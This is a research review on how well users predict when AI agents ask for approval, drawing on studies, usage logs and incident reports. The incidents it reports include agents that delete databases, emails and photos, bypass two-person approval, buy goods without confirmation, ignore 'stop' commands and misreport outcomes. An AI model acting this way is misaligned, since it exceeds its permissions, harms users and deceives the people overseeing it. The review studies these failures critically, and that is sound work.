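*Neural Transparency* (2025) had people write standing instructions for a chatbot and predict which traits the instructions would bring out. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements taken inside the model, not with the chatbot's behavior. Predictions and measurements correlated fairly well for empathy (r = 0.68), but overall, participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. People can therefore predict which instructions will bring out more of a trait while consistently misjudging how much.

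*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) reports that participants who had fully worked out an algorithm's rule predicted its behaviour with 97.5 per cent accuracy on average. Working out the rule was harder than applying it. With algorithms that the researchers had designed to suit human understanding, 61 per cent of participants had an idea of the rule that matched it highly or completely. Fewer than 1 per cent did with the other algorithms, such as one that ranked things by how many commas they contained or one that added random noise to a familiar rule. An agent that follows a fixed, familiar rule about when to ask should be easier to learn than one whose model decides case by case, although the algorithms in the study were much simpler than agents.

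*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tests the reverse, how well a system can predict which permissions a user will grant. The system's high-confidence predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time. When it had no record of the user's earlier choices, its predictions were right 66.9 per cent of the time.

A fairly simple test could involve showing users an agent in a particular setting and asking which actions on a list it will stop to get approval for. The researcher would then record what the agent does. Users have to make their predictions before the agent starts, because each approval request reveals an answer. The table shows invented results for Ana and Ben, two users of the folder-tidying agent.

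| Action | What the agent does | What Ana expects | What Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the budget spreadsheet | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Move photographs to a subfolder | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Rename the report drafts | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Rewrite a paragraph in a draft | Acts | **Asks** | Acts |
| Delete duplicate photographs | Acts | **Asks** | Acts |
| Delete the budget spreadsheet | Acts | **Asks** | Acts |
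| Run a script | Asks | Asks | **Acts** |
| Install a program | Asks | Asks | **Acts** |
| Change a file outside the folder | Asks | Asks | **Acts** |
| Email the report to a colleague | Asks | Asks | Asks |

The agent asks before four of the ten actions. Ana expects it to ask before seven, including those four, so she is right about seven actions and wrong about three (in bold). Ben expects it to ask only before sending the email, and he is also right about seven, so both are 70 per cent accurate.

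In all three of her errors, Ana expects the agent to check with her when it won't. If she goes to lunch because she thinks it will stop before deleting anything, she may come back to find that it has deleted the only copy of the spreadsheet. Ben's errors waste his time but don't lose his files, because the agent prompts him when he doesn't expect it to. He may return from lunch to find that it has been waiting an hour for permission to run a script, or he may stay and watch it when he didn't need to.

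Researchers should therefore report separately how often users expect the agent to ask when it doesn't, and how often they fail to expect it to ask when it does. Ana expects the agent to ask before seven actions, but it asks before only four of them. She foresees only three of the six actions it takes without asking. Ben foresees all six, but only one of the four times it asks.

A high accuracy score can also overstate how well a user understands the agent. Someone who knew nothing about this agent and answered "acts" every time would score 60 per cent, only one action fewer than Ana or Ben. If the agent asked before only one action in ten, the same answer would score 90 per cent. Researchers need to compare users' scores with this baseline, and should probably give more weight to errors about actions that are hard to undo. If an earlier version of the draft survives, Ana's mistake about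 the paragraph matters less than her mistake about the spreadsheet, because the paragraph can be restored.

If a model decides when to ask, one run isn't enough to test whether users can predict what it will do. The researcher could repeat the task and have users give the probability that the agent will ask, instead of a yes or no. These predictions can be scored with a standard measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the agent asks, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent asks in seven runs out of ten. A user who is certain that it will ask scores 0.30, because they are completely wrong in three runs. A user who recognises that the agent is inconsistent and puts the chance at 70 per cent does better, scoring (0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²), or 0.21.

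*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a related check for people who review an agent's work. Before seeing the answer, reviewers would predict which resources an action will affect and find the way to reverse it, and someone would record their mistakes. The proposal has no results yet, and it concerns an action's effects more than whether the agent will ask, but one test could cover both. It could also have users say whether the agent will report each unprompted action, and how they would stop it.

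The researcher should also record what the product's documentation says about each action, to separate users' mistakes from faults in the product. If the documentation said that this agent asks before every deletion, two of Ana's three errors would count as product faults.

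## What mistaken beliefs do users form, and what follows from them?

In the invented test above, Ana wrongly expected the agent to ask before deleting a file. Users of real agents have made similar mistakes, and some have lost data or money. They may believe that an agent will pause before doing anything irreversible, or that an instruction in the chat makes it technically unable to disobey. They may also believe that a request for information can't lead it to act, that its access ends with the task, or that it will stop when told to. Others expect the agent to work alone and find that it keeps asking questions. Few accounts record what the user believed beforehand, so the belief is often inferred from what the agent did and how the user reacted.

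### Expecting a pause before anything irreversible

Pochampally and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent took an irreversible step without pausing. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The students worked with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task. The table shows three of the average ratings.

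| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, the agent sent the message without showing it to the student first. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 wanted a preview. Sending the email was part of the task, and at least one student had told the agent to do it. That student still thought there should be "a guardrail" to hold the message until a person had reviewed it, because they might have wanted to add or leave out context. A user who types "write to my professor and send it"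 may want the agent to send the email without checking back, or may expect to review it first.

High stakes alone don't explain the students' reaction. Pochampally and colleagues designed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but it was the one where students least wanted the agent to ask first. The agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check its answer before submitting.

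The researchers class the reaction to the email as delegation regret, not automation surprise. In automation surprise, such as when an aircraft suddenly dives, the pilot needs to know why, so explaining the action afterwards would help. The students knew that the agent had sent an email, and most thought the email was adequate, but they wished it had asked first, so an explanation afterwards would not help them.

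The distinction is less clear in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the file. The researchers count this as delegation regret too, but it somewhat resembles an automation surprise.

Delegation regret doesn't prove that the user had a mistaken belief. A student could know that the agent would send the email immediately and still dislike that it did. The experiment measured whether students wanted the agent to ask, not whether they expected it to. Their ratings of how well they understood what the agent would do didn't differ significantly between the tasks, so there is no clear sign that they found the email task less predictable.

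Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge several confounds. The email and assignment tasks differed in reversibility, type of action, social consequences and whether another person saw the result, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Every student did the tasks in the same order. The version of OpenClaw they used sends email without a preview, so the finding partly reflects one product's design. The email task also had the lowest success rating, which suggests that some students were unhappy with the email itself. Finally, asking what was risky prompts people to name a risk.

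A case involving Claude Cowork had worse consequences. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, describes a user who asked Cowork to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Someone who gives an agent this job presumably expects it to ask before removing anything precious.

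It is unclear what kind of mistake this was, because the summary doesn't give the permission setting or what the user had approved. The incident database it draws on describes the deletion as alleged. If the user had approved deletions without realising that this covered the photographs, they misunderstood the permission. If the setting was labelled as requiring confirmation before each deletion, either the label was wrong or the agent exceeded its setting.

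Other users have complained about agents that don't pause to ask. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent departed from what its user expected. They found 6,623 and classed 276 as "under-escalation", in which an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. One user complained that GitHub's Copilot doesn't stop and ask as a human co-developer would.

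That complaint paraphrases a real post. The study also contains longer stories, such as one in which an agent makes small changes to a user's code and then publishes them to a shared repository without asking. A model wrote these stories for a survey, drawing on 10 to 15 real reports for each type of failure, and the researchers told it to change identifying details. The stories show what the researchers mean by each type of failure, but they aren't evidence that those particular events happened.

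### Treating an instruction as a lock

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore*, 2025). On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live database (Tom's Hardware), which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use the product for real work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

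The deletion happened during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", and accounts differ on what that was. Fortune describes it as a protective measure that the system was under, while Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. If the freeze was a product feature, its label implied protection that it didn't provide. If it was only an instruction, Lemkin had no setting to misread and the agent had none to exceed. In that case, the agent disobeyed him, and his mistake was to expect an instruction to make the agent unable to act.

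The response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, fits the second reading somewhat better. He wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and, according to Dhaka Stream, acknowledged a problem with the agent making changes during a freeze. This suggests nothing in the software blocked the command, though it doesn't rule out a freeze feature that failed.

An instruction in the chat affects only which actions the model attempts. Wang and colleagues point out that the model weighs a typed prohibition against the user's other requests. If the agent's password had given it read-only access to the live database, its command to delete the data would have failed.

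Lemkin also seems to have believed the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described how to roll back a project, including changes to its database. It described rollbacks as affecting the "development environment", so a reader might have doubted that they covered live data. But Masad said there were backups, and Replit recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

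Agents fail to follow instructions fairly often, at least in what people post about them. Mittal and colleagues classed 863 of their 6,623 instances as violations of an explicit instruction about how to do the work, such as "ask before editing". They also asked 73 frequent users of agents how they would respond to different failures. Among people who had experienced the failure in question, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of proposals. This may well help, since models follow many instructions, but the agent can still fail to follow the new ones. When an agent had overstepped its authority, people tended to propose changing its permissions instead.

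### Expecting a question to stay a question

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, he gave Operator his address and the logins for some grocery delivery services. He didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

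Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a service with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, the figure given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported the total as $19.68.

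This case is the easiest here to classify because the agent broke OpenAI's documented rule. OpenAI said that Operator should get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, and admitted that the agent had failed to do so. Fowler's expectation that it wouldn't buy anything on its own therefore matched the documentation. OpenAI also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies this wasn't the only time.

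It is unclear why Operator went from comparing prices to paying. Fowler's permission to add eggs to an order may have played a part, although he gave it for a different shop and only to check a price. Operator had to stop for a password because it didn't have one, but once logged in to an account with a saved card, it could complete the purchase without anything more from Fowler. A user who has seen an agent stop at several login screens could easily expect it to stop at the checkout too.

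According to AARP, OpenAI later said that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask permission before actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. Operator had broken much the same rule. The newer product may follow it more reliably, but users can't tell from the wording whether it does.

### Assuming that access ends with the task

People usually grant an agent access for a particular job, and may assume that the access ends with the job and covers only what the job needs. Michael and Roesner found that a reopened Claude Cowork session still had its earlier access to a folder. Wang and colleagues identified 44 incidents, some with serious consequences, in which permission given for one purpose extended to other activities.

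In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had granted the access for the engineer's own role, and Kiro used it to act on a decision the engineer hadn't made.

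Access can also be broader than its stated purpose from the start. An agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS when it used a digital key that someone had issued for managing web domains. The key also gave access to delete live data, and the agent deleted the company's live database and backups. A person who remembers only why they created a key may not know that it allows this.

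Withdrawing access to data may not stop an AI assistant from returning it. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it could still reach stored copies.

In each of these cases, someone could have known the agent's approval setting and still underestimated what it could do. But the summaries don't record what the engineer or the company's staff believed about the agent's access, and some of them may not have thought about it.

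### Counting on "stop"

A director at Meta who researches alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, watched an OpenClaw agent start bulk-deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

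The agent clearly didn't stop when she told it to. It's unclear whether the deletions also went beyond a setting, because the summary doesn't include what she had asked the agent to do with the inbox or whether it needed approval before deleting anything. It also doesn't explain why her commands had no effect. The software may not have passed them to the model until the agent had finished a series of actions, or the model may have received them and continued. In either case, a typed "stop" is another instruction, with the same weakness as a typed freeze. Shutting down the program worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

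Even a reliable stop button only helps if someone can press it in time. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a real opportunity to prevent its effects, and 54 of these involved agents working with little supervision. Fowler had no chance to refuse the eggs, because he learned about the purchase from his bank card.

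Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. At an Australian telecommunications company, an automated system kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Each failed attempt gave the system time to send more, and shutting it down would not have called back the technicians already on the road.

### Expecting independence and getting questions

Some users make the opposite mistake, like Ben in the invented test, and expect an agent to keep working when it actually stops repeatedly. Mittal and colleagues use the term "over-escalation" for cases where an agent asks for confirmation when it should clearly have gone ahead, and they found 81 instances. In one of their composed scenarios, a user has given an agent clear instructions and permission to edit, but it keeps presenting versions of its plan and waiting for the user to click "continue".

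The user usually just loses time. For example, someone who leaves the agent to work overnight may find a question waiting in the morning. Survey participants rated over-escalation one of the mildest failures, with an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, but placed under-escalation among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice.

The indirect effects of frequent questions may be worse. A user who is tired of questions may approve them without reading or choose a setting that asks less, and then face the risks of an agent that doesn't pause. Users may also take the questions as a sign that the agent is cautious. Fowler complained that constant pausing for information was one of Operator's biggest limitations, yet Operator also bought eggs without asking.

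Some users respond by supervising the agent closely. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions because it so often departs from the request, and who says the work takes several times longer than it would without the agent. Futurism quotes a reviewer, Metz, who was willing to watch Operator closely for a test but warned that people may prefer to do a job themselves if they can't trust an agent to act alone. After the OpenClaw experiment, nine of the 20 students said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks. These users gain less from delegating, even if the agent never does any damage.

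### How common these mistakes are

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to more than one type. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved in everything the system contributed, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system led and the person delegated, approved or observed. All 12 types appeared in both groups. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots, image generators or voice assistants, which can do less on their own than a coding agent.

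The most common type was boundary violation, in which a system goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. There were 261 such incidents, 170 low autonomy and 91 high. In a low-autonomy example, a student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy example, a software project's maintainer rejected code from an agent because AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination, although its task was only to contribute code.

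The 261 cases include people who couldn't tell what a system had access to, as well as people who misjudged an agent's autonomy level. Snapchat's chatbot, for example, told a user that it didn't have their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Although the category's definition refers to what users understood, the researchers coded incidents from observable evidence in news reports and other sources, and avoided guessing at anyone's state of mind.

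Limited visibility, where the user can't tell what the system is doing, has done or plans to do, accounted for only 38 incidents, split evenly between low and high autonomy. An Amazon Alexa device recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. With more autonomous systems, users can be unaware of a whole series of actions, as with the family photographs, or of actions still to come. One attacker got into a trading agent's control panel and instructed it to move funds. Nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone. The count of 38 may be too low, because actions that nobody notices are unlikely to be reported.

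Wang and colleagues wanted to divide autonomy more finely, but the reports rarely give enough detail about approval requirements, background work or the range of actions open to the system. An agent therefore counts as high autonomy whether its user approved a plan in advance or saw only a summary at the end. The databases also don't record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether it ever had to ask for approval. The incidents therefore can't show whether a particular permission setting prevents a particular mistake.

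The counts also don't show how often any failure happens. Public databases favour severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. They miss problems that a company catches internally and don't record how many people used the same systems without trouble. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products and changing news coverage. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study.

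Reddit posts have similar problems. Under-escalation appeared over three times as often as over-escalation, but people are probably more likely to post about an unwanted deletion than an unnecessary question. The model that classified the posts was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures in a check against human judgements.

Mittal and colleagues' survey gives a better idea of what people have experienced, though each type of failure had only 14 to 17 raters. Asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After participants read descriptions and scenarios, at least one reported having experienced each type. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants reported experiencing it (a rank correlation of 0.03,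 where 1 would be a perfect match). The survey still depends on people noticing what the agent did, so it too will undercount actions that agents take out of sight.

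## Does experience give users a truer picture?

The students who regretted the email OpenClaw sent without review had never used such an agent before. Someone who works with an agent every day has seen hundreds of times whether it asks before acting, and should be better at predicting what it will do. Usage logs show that experienced users supervise agents differently, but not what those users expect an agent to do. Surveys also suggest that some people pay less attention as they get used to an agent.

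### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence. The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents customers had built on its models. To protect privacy, its researchers had Claude classify the conversations and saw only grouped results, excluding groups that were too small.

The study uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent works independently of human direction and oversight. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. A session usually contains several turns.

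| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) | Sessions |
| Interruptions | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% | Turns |

The 9 per cent is a share of turns, so it doesn't mean that experienced users interrupt only 9 per cent of their sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns. If interruptions were spread evenly, new users would interrupt at least once in about 19 per cent of four-turn sessions, and experienced users in about 31 per cent.

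During the first study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have wanted fewer prompts all along and taken a while to change the setting. Sessions now start in auto mode, so repeating the study could well produce a different curve.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred more autonomy from the start. Others may have disliked what the agent did unprompted and stopped using it, so they would be missing from the experienced group.

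Users who know more about the subject of a task also tend to give the agent more to do. In the later study, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. Differences in the work and the people explain much of this gap. After Anthropic adjusted for them, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with about 9 per cent more actions. But expertise in a task doesn't include knowledge of the agent, so an expert bookkeeper may not know whether the agent will ask before deleting a ledger.

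### How often the agent stops itself

An agent that shows no permission prompts can still stop to ask a question, so its effective autonomy depends partly on how often the model does this. Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises.

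By Claude's own classification, only 11 per cent of these stops sought approval or confirmation before an action, while 35 per cent offered the user a choice between approaches and 21 per cent gathered test results or other diagnostic information. So a user who has learned over hundreds of sessions that Claude often asks has learned mainly about its requests for information rather than for permission.

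In an independent dataset, by contrast, users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent.

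These results may be compatible. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only the questions Claude asks through a dedicated tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Their sample is also narrow. It covers early adopters working on public code, about 16 per cent of sessions come from a single project, and the logs omit sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. Still, the difference means Anthropic's ranking may not hold outside its own data and definitions.

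### Better judgement or less attention?

Anthropic interprets its figures as evidence that users change their strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have developed better instincts for when to do so. The rise in interruptions supports this reading, since people who had stopped watching would probably interrupt less.

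One detail in the SWE-chat data also supports it. Presenting a finished plan accounts for only 0.1 per cent of all the agent's tool calls, but 14.7 per cent of the last calls before an interruption. Users often step in after the agent has settled on a plan and before it changes any code, which is a good time to intervene. However, part of this pattern may come from how the software records a rejected plan.

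Experienced users could also be interrupting more while paying less attention. A user who sees a prompt can refuse an unwanted action, while a user who auto-approves everything has to interrupt the agent to stop one, so interruptions could rise even if people catch no more mistakes than before. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

Users often interrupt for reasons unrelated to permission. According to Anthropic, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent. Stopping an unauthorised action was not among the common reasons, although some cases of "doing too much" may have involved one.

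The interruption rate can rise while users catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent does something unwanted in six of a new user's first 100 turns, and the user interrupts five of them. Later, the user gives it harder work, and it does something unwanted in 20 turns out of 100, of which the user interrupts nine. The interruption rate has risen from 5 to 9 per cent, as in Anthropic's data, but the share of unwanted actions the user interrupts has fallen from 83 to 45 per cent.

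To find out which interpretation is right, researchers would need to know how often the agent did something worth stopping and whether users stopped it in time. Logs can record which setting was on, when a person clicked, and how long a prompt stayed open, but not whether the person read the prompt or what they expected to happen next.

Logs also don't show whether a silent user is watching or has left the room. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from companies and measures supervision by how much of a turn the user is active. Among the longest 0.1 per cent of turns, 83 per cent had low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30 per cent of the time, though some of those users may have been reading every line.

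Surveys give some support to both readings. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of a tool that displays a coding agent's steps, participants didn't follow the record continuously. Some checked it often to feel in control, while others cared mainly about the result, a difference that an average across all experienced users would not show.

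Much of users' supervision also comes too late to prevent problems. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or complained about finished work after about 46 per cent of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Between February and the latest months of their data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent, while the interruption rate stayed about the same.

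Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and its conclusion suits the company. It advises against rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The company is open about the study's limits, and few others have comparable data. But outsiders can't check the underlying sessions, and Claude did much of the classifying.

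### Approving without reading

How people respond to prompts is further evidence of inattention. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of prompts but doesn't give the period, the number of users or the method of counting.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 93 of an agent's 100 proposed actions are reasonable, a careful reader will approve 93. What matters is how people handle the other seven. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes closer to measuring this, with an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

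In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6 per cent of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" as the requests kept looking similar.

Not everyone changes in this way. Another interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People who skim routine prompts may still notice a dangerous one if it looks different from the rest.

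Users may approve permission prompts without noticing what they say because of habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. The prompts look much alike, and nearly all are harmless. The user learns that reading them takes time and almost never changes the answer, and eventually clicks as soon as one appears. Wu and colleagues cite brain-imaging research on how people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Tiredness can have the same effect, but it goes away with rest, whereas a habituated user may click through even the first prompt of the morning.

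Habituated users have correctly learned that most prompts are safe to approve, which is why they are likely to miss one that isn't.

When a user approves every request without reading it, the agent still asks for approval, so its configured and effective levels have not changed. But the user's judgement no longer affects what the agent does, and they find out what it did only if they look afterwards. This user is nominally an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale but in practice has the role of an observer.

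A user who clicks "approve" all day may be worse off than one who deliberately turned the approval prompts off, because they may feel that they are already checking the agent's actions. A user who knows that nobody is checking has a reason to keep backups or confine the agent to one folder.

Unread approvals can also mislead an automatic reviewer. Anthropic says that auto mode's reviewer has mistaken earlier approvals of similar actions for consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

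Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people read prompts more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since quick approval can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions.

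### When an update changes the agent

Developers change their agents often, and each change can make users' knowledge outdated. For example, when Claude Code's starting mode changed from Manual to auto, users who had learned to expect a prompt before each edit could no longer rely on getting one.

Users can also be wrong about their own saved rules. When a session enters auto mode, Anthropic drops rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for all shell commands, but keeps narrower ones. So a command the user permanently approved months ago may go to the reviewer, which can block it.

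Codex changed in a similar way in April 2026, when OpenAI introduced its optional automatic reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99 per cent of the actions it examines. Under manual approval, a user could learn that a session without requests meant the agent had stayed inside its boundary. That inference no longer holds with the reviewer on, because the agent may have crossed the boundary many times without asking the user.

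Some users of the new feature don't know what it does. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the reviewer accounted for far more turns in the past month than the models they selected. The user asks what triggers it, what it does and whether they can disable it. One post can't show how common this confusion is, but this person noticed the reviewer on a usage dashboard, which many users may never open.

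A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the settings stay the same. Jellyfish Research found that the longest Claude Code turns with the model Opus 4.6 held steady at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, the longest turns rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. This differs from Anthropic's earlier finding that turn length grew smoothly across model releases. The rise is weak evidence that the agent did more without asking, because long turns can be mostly waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because an automated build-and-test process hadn't finished.

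None of these studies tested users' predictions before and after an update. Experienced users might do worse than newcomers on such a test for a while after the update. For example, someone with a year of practice in Claude Code may dismiss the notice that a session has started in auto mode as they would any other prompt, while a newcomer may read it.

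## What makes an agent's autonomy level easier to understand?

A remedy can help users predict what an agent will do, or it can reduce the harm when they predict wrongly. In the invented test, a nightly backup would have saved Ana's budget spreadsheet, but she would still have wrongly expected a prompt. Researchers have tested several remedies on people, but they mostly measured task time, preferences and which actions people allowed, not whether people could predict when the agent would ask.

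### Labels and standing indicators

A product can keep a written rule on the screen for when the agent currently asks permission. Claude Code's status bar shows the name of the mode, but not the other settings that affect when the agent asks. A more useful indicator would show the rule, such as "edits files without asking, asks before running commands", and would update whenever another setting changed what the agent could do.

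Research on vehicles gives some reason to expect an indicator of an agent's autonomy level to help, since a system's name alone changed what drivers thought was safe. But drivers and pilots often missed a symbol that had dimmed or disappeared, so when an agent stops asking for approval, its indicator should show this explicitly rather than just remove the old symbol.

*AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, gives users a mode selector and a list of the permissions they have granted. When it refuses access, it also shows which permission is missing. The list is more informative than the name of a mode, but it can still mislead. If one permission covers a user's October appointments and another covers the whole calendar, the agent can still access the October appointments after the user removes the first permission. The system leaves users to manage such overlaps.

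To be accurate, an indicator must also match what the software does. Michael and Roesner argue that permission systems must be transparent about when and how they use a language model to make decisions. For the email draft they tested, "An AI reviewer may approve this for you" would probably have been a more accurate label than "Needs approval".

Indicators take up little screen space, but a rule with many exceptions needs a long label, which users may stop noticing. Researchers could run a simple test by showing some people the name of a mode and others the rule in words, then comparing how well each group predicts the agent's next ten actions.

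### Previews of particular actions

A preview shows the user an action before the agent takes it, such as the text of an email or a list of files to delete. It is most useful for actions that the user can't undo or that other people will see, like the email that most of the OpenClaw students wanted to check first.

When an agent previews an action, users don't have to predict it, but they learn a general rule only if the product is consistent. They can rely on seeing the next outgoing message before it is sent if the agent previews every one, but not if a model decides which messages to preview.

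The preview also has to match what the agent will do. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people using existing agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the action it took. In one case, the agent's activity list recorded a click on the date 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Designers should build previews from the command the software is about to run, not from the model's description of it.

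Users would probably give one list of sixty files more attention than sixty separate previews, because each preview interrupts them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions, and keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. The second recommendation matters for previews because a user who approved a list of duplicates has not approved a file the agent adds later.

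### Rules for each type of action

Many systems let users set a rule for each type of action, such as allowing edits but asking before deletions. Making these rules both easy to write and reliable is difficult. Of the 21 research proposals Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 try to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 express the rules in a formal language, and 12 enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none fully achieves all three.

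Plain-language permissions are easy to write, but software has to convert them into rules it can enforce. In *AC4A*, a user can type a request to give the agent access to their July calendar, and a language model converts it into a formal permission. The user can review and change this permission before it takes effect. Without this review, the user wouldn't know what rule the software would follow.

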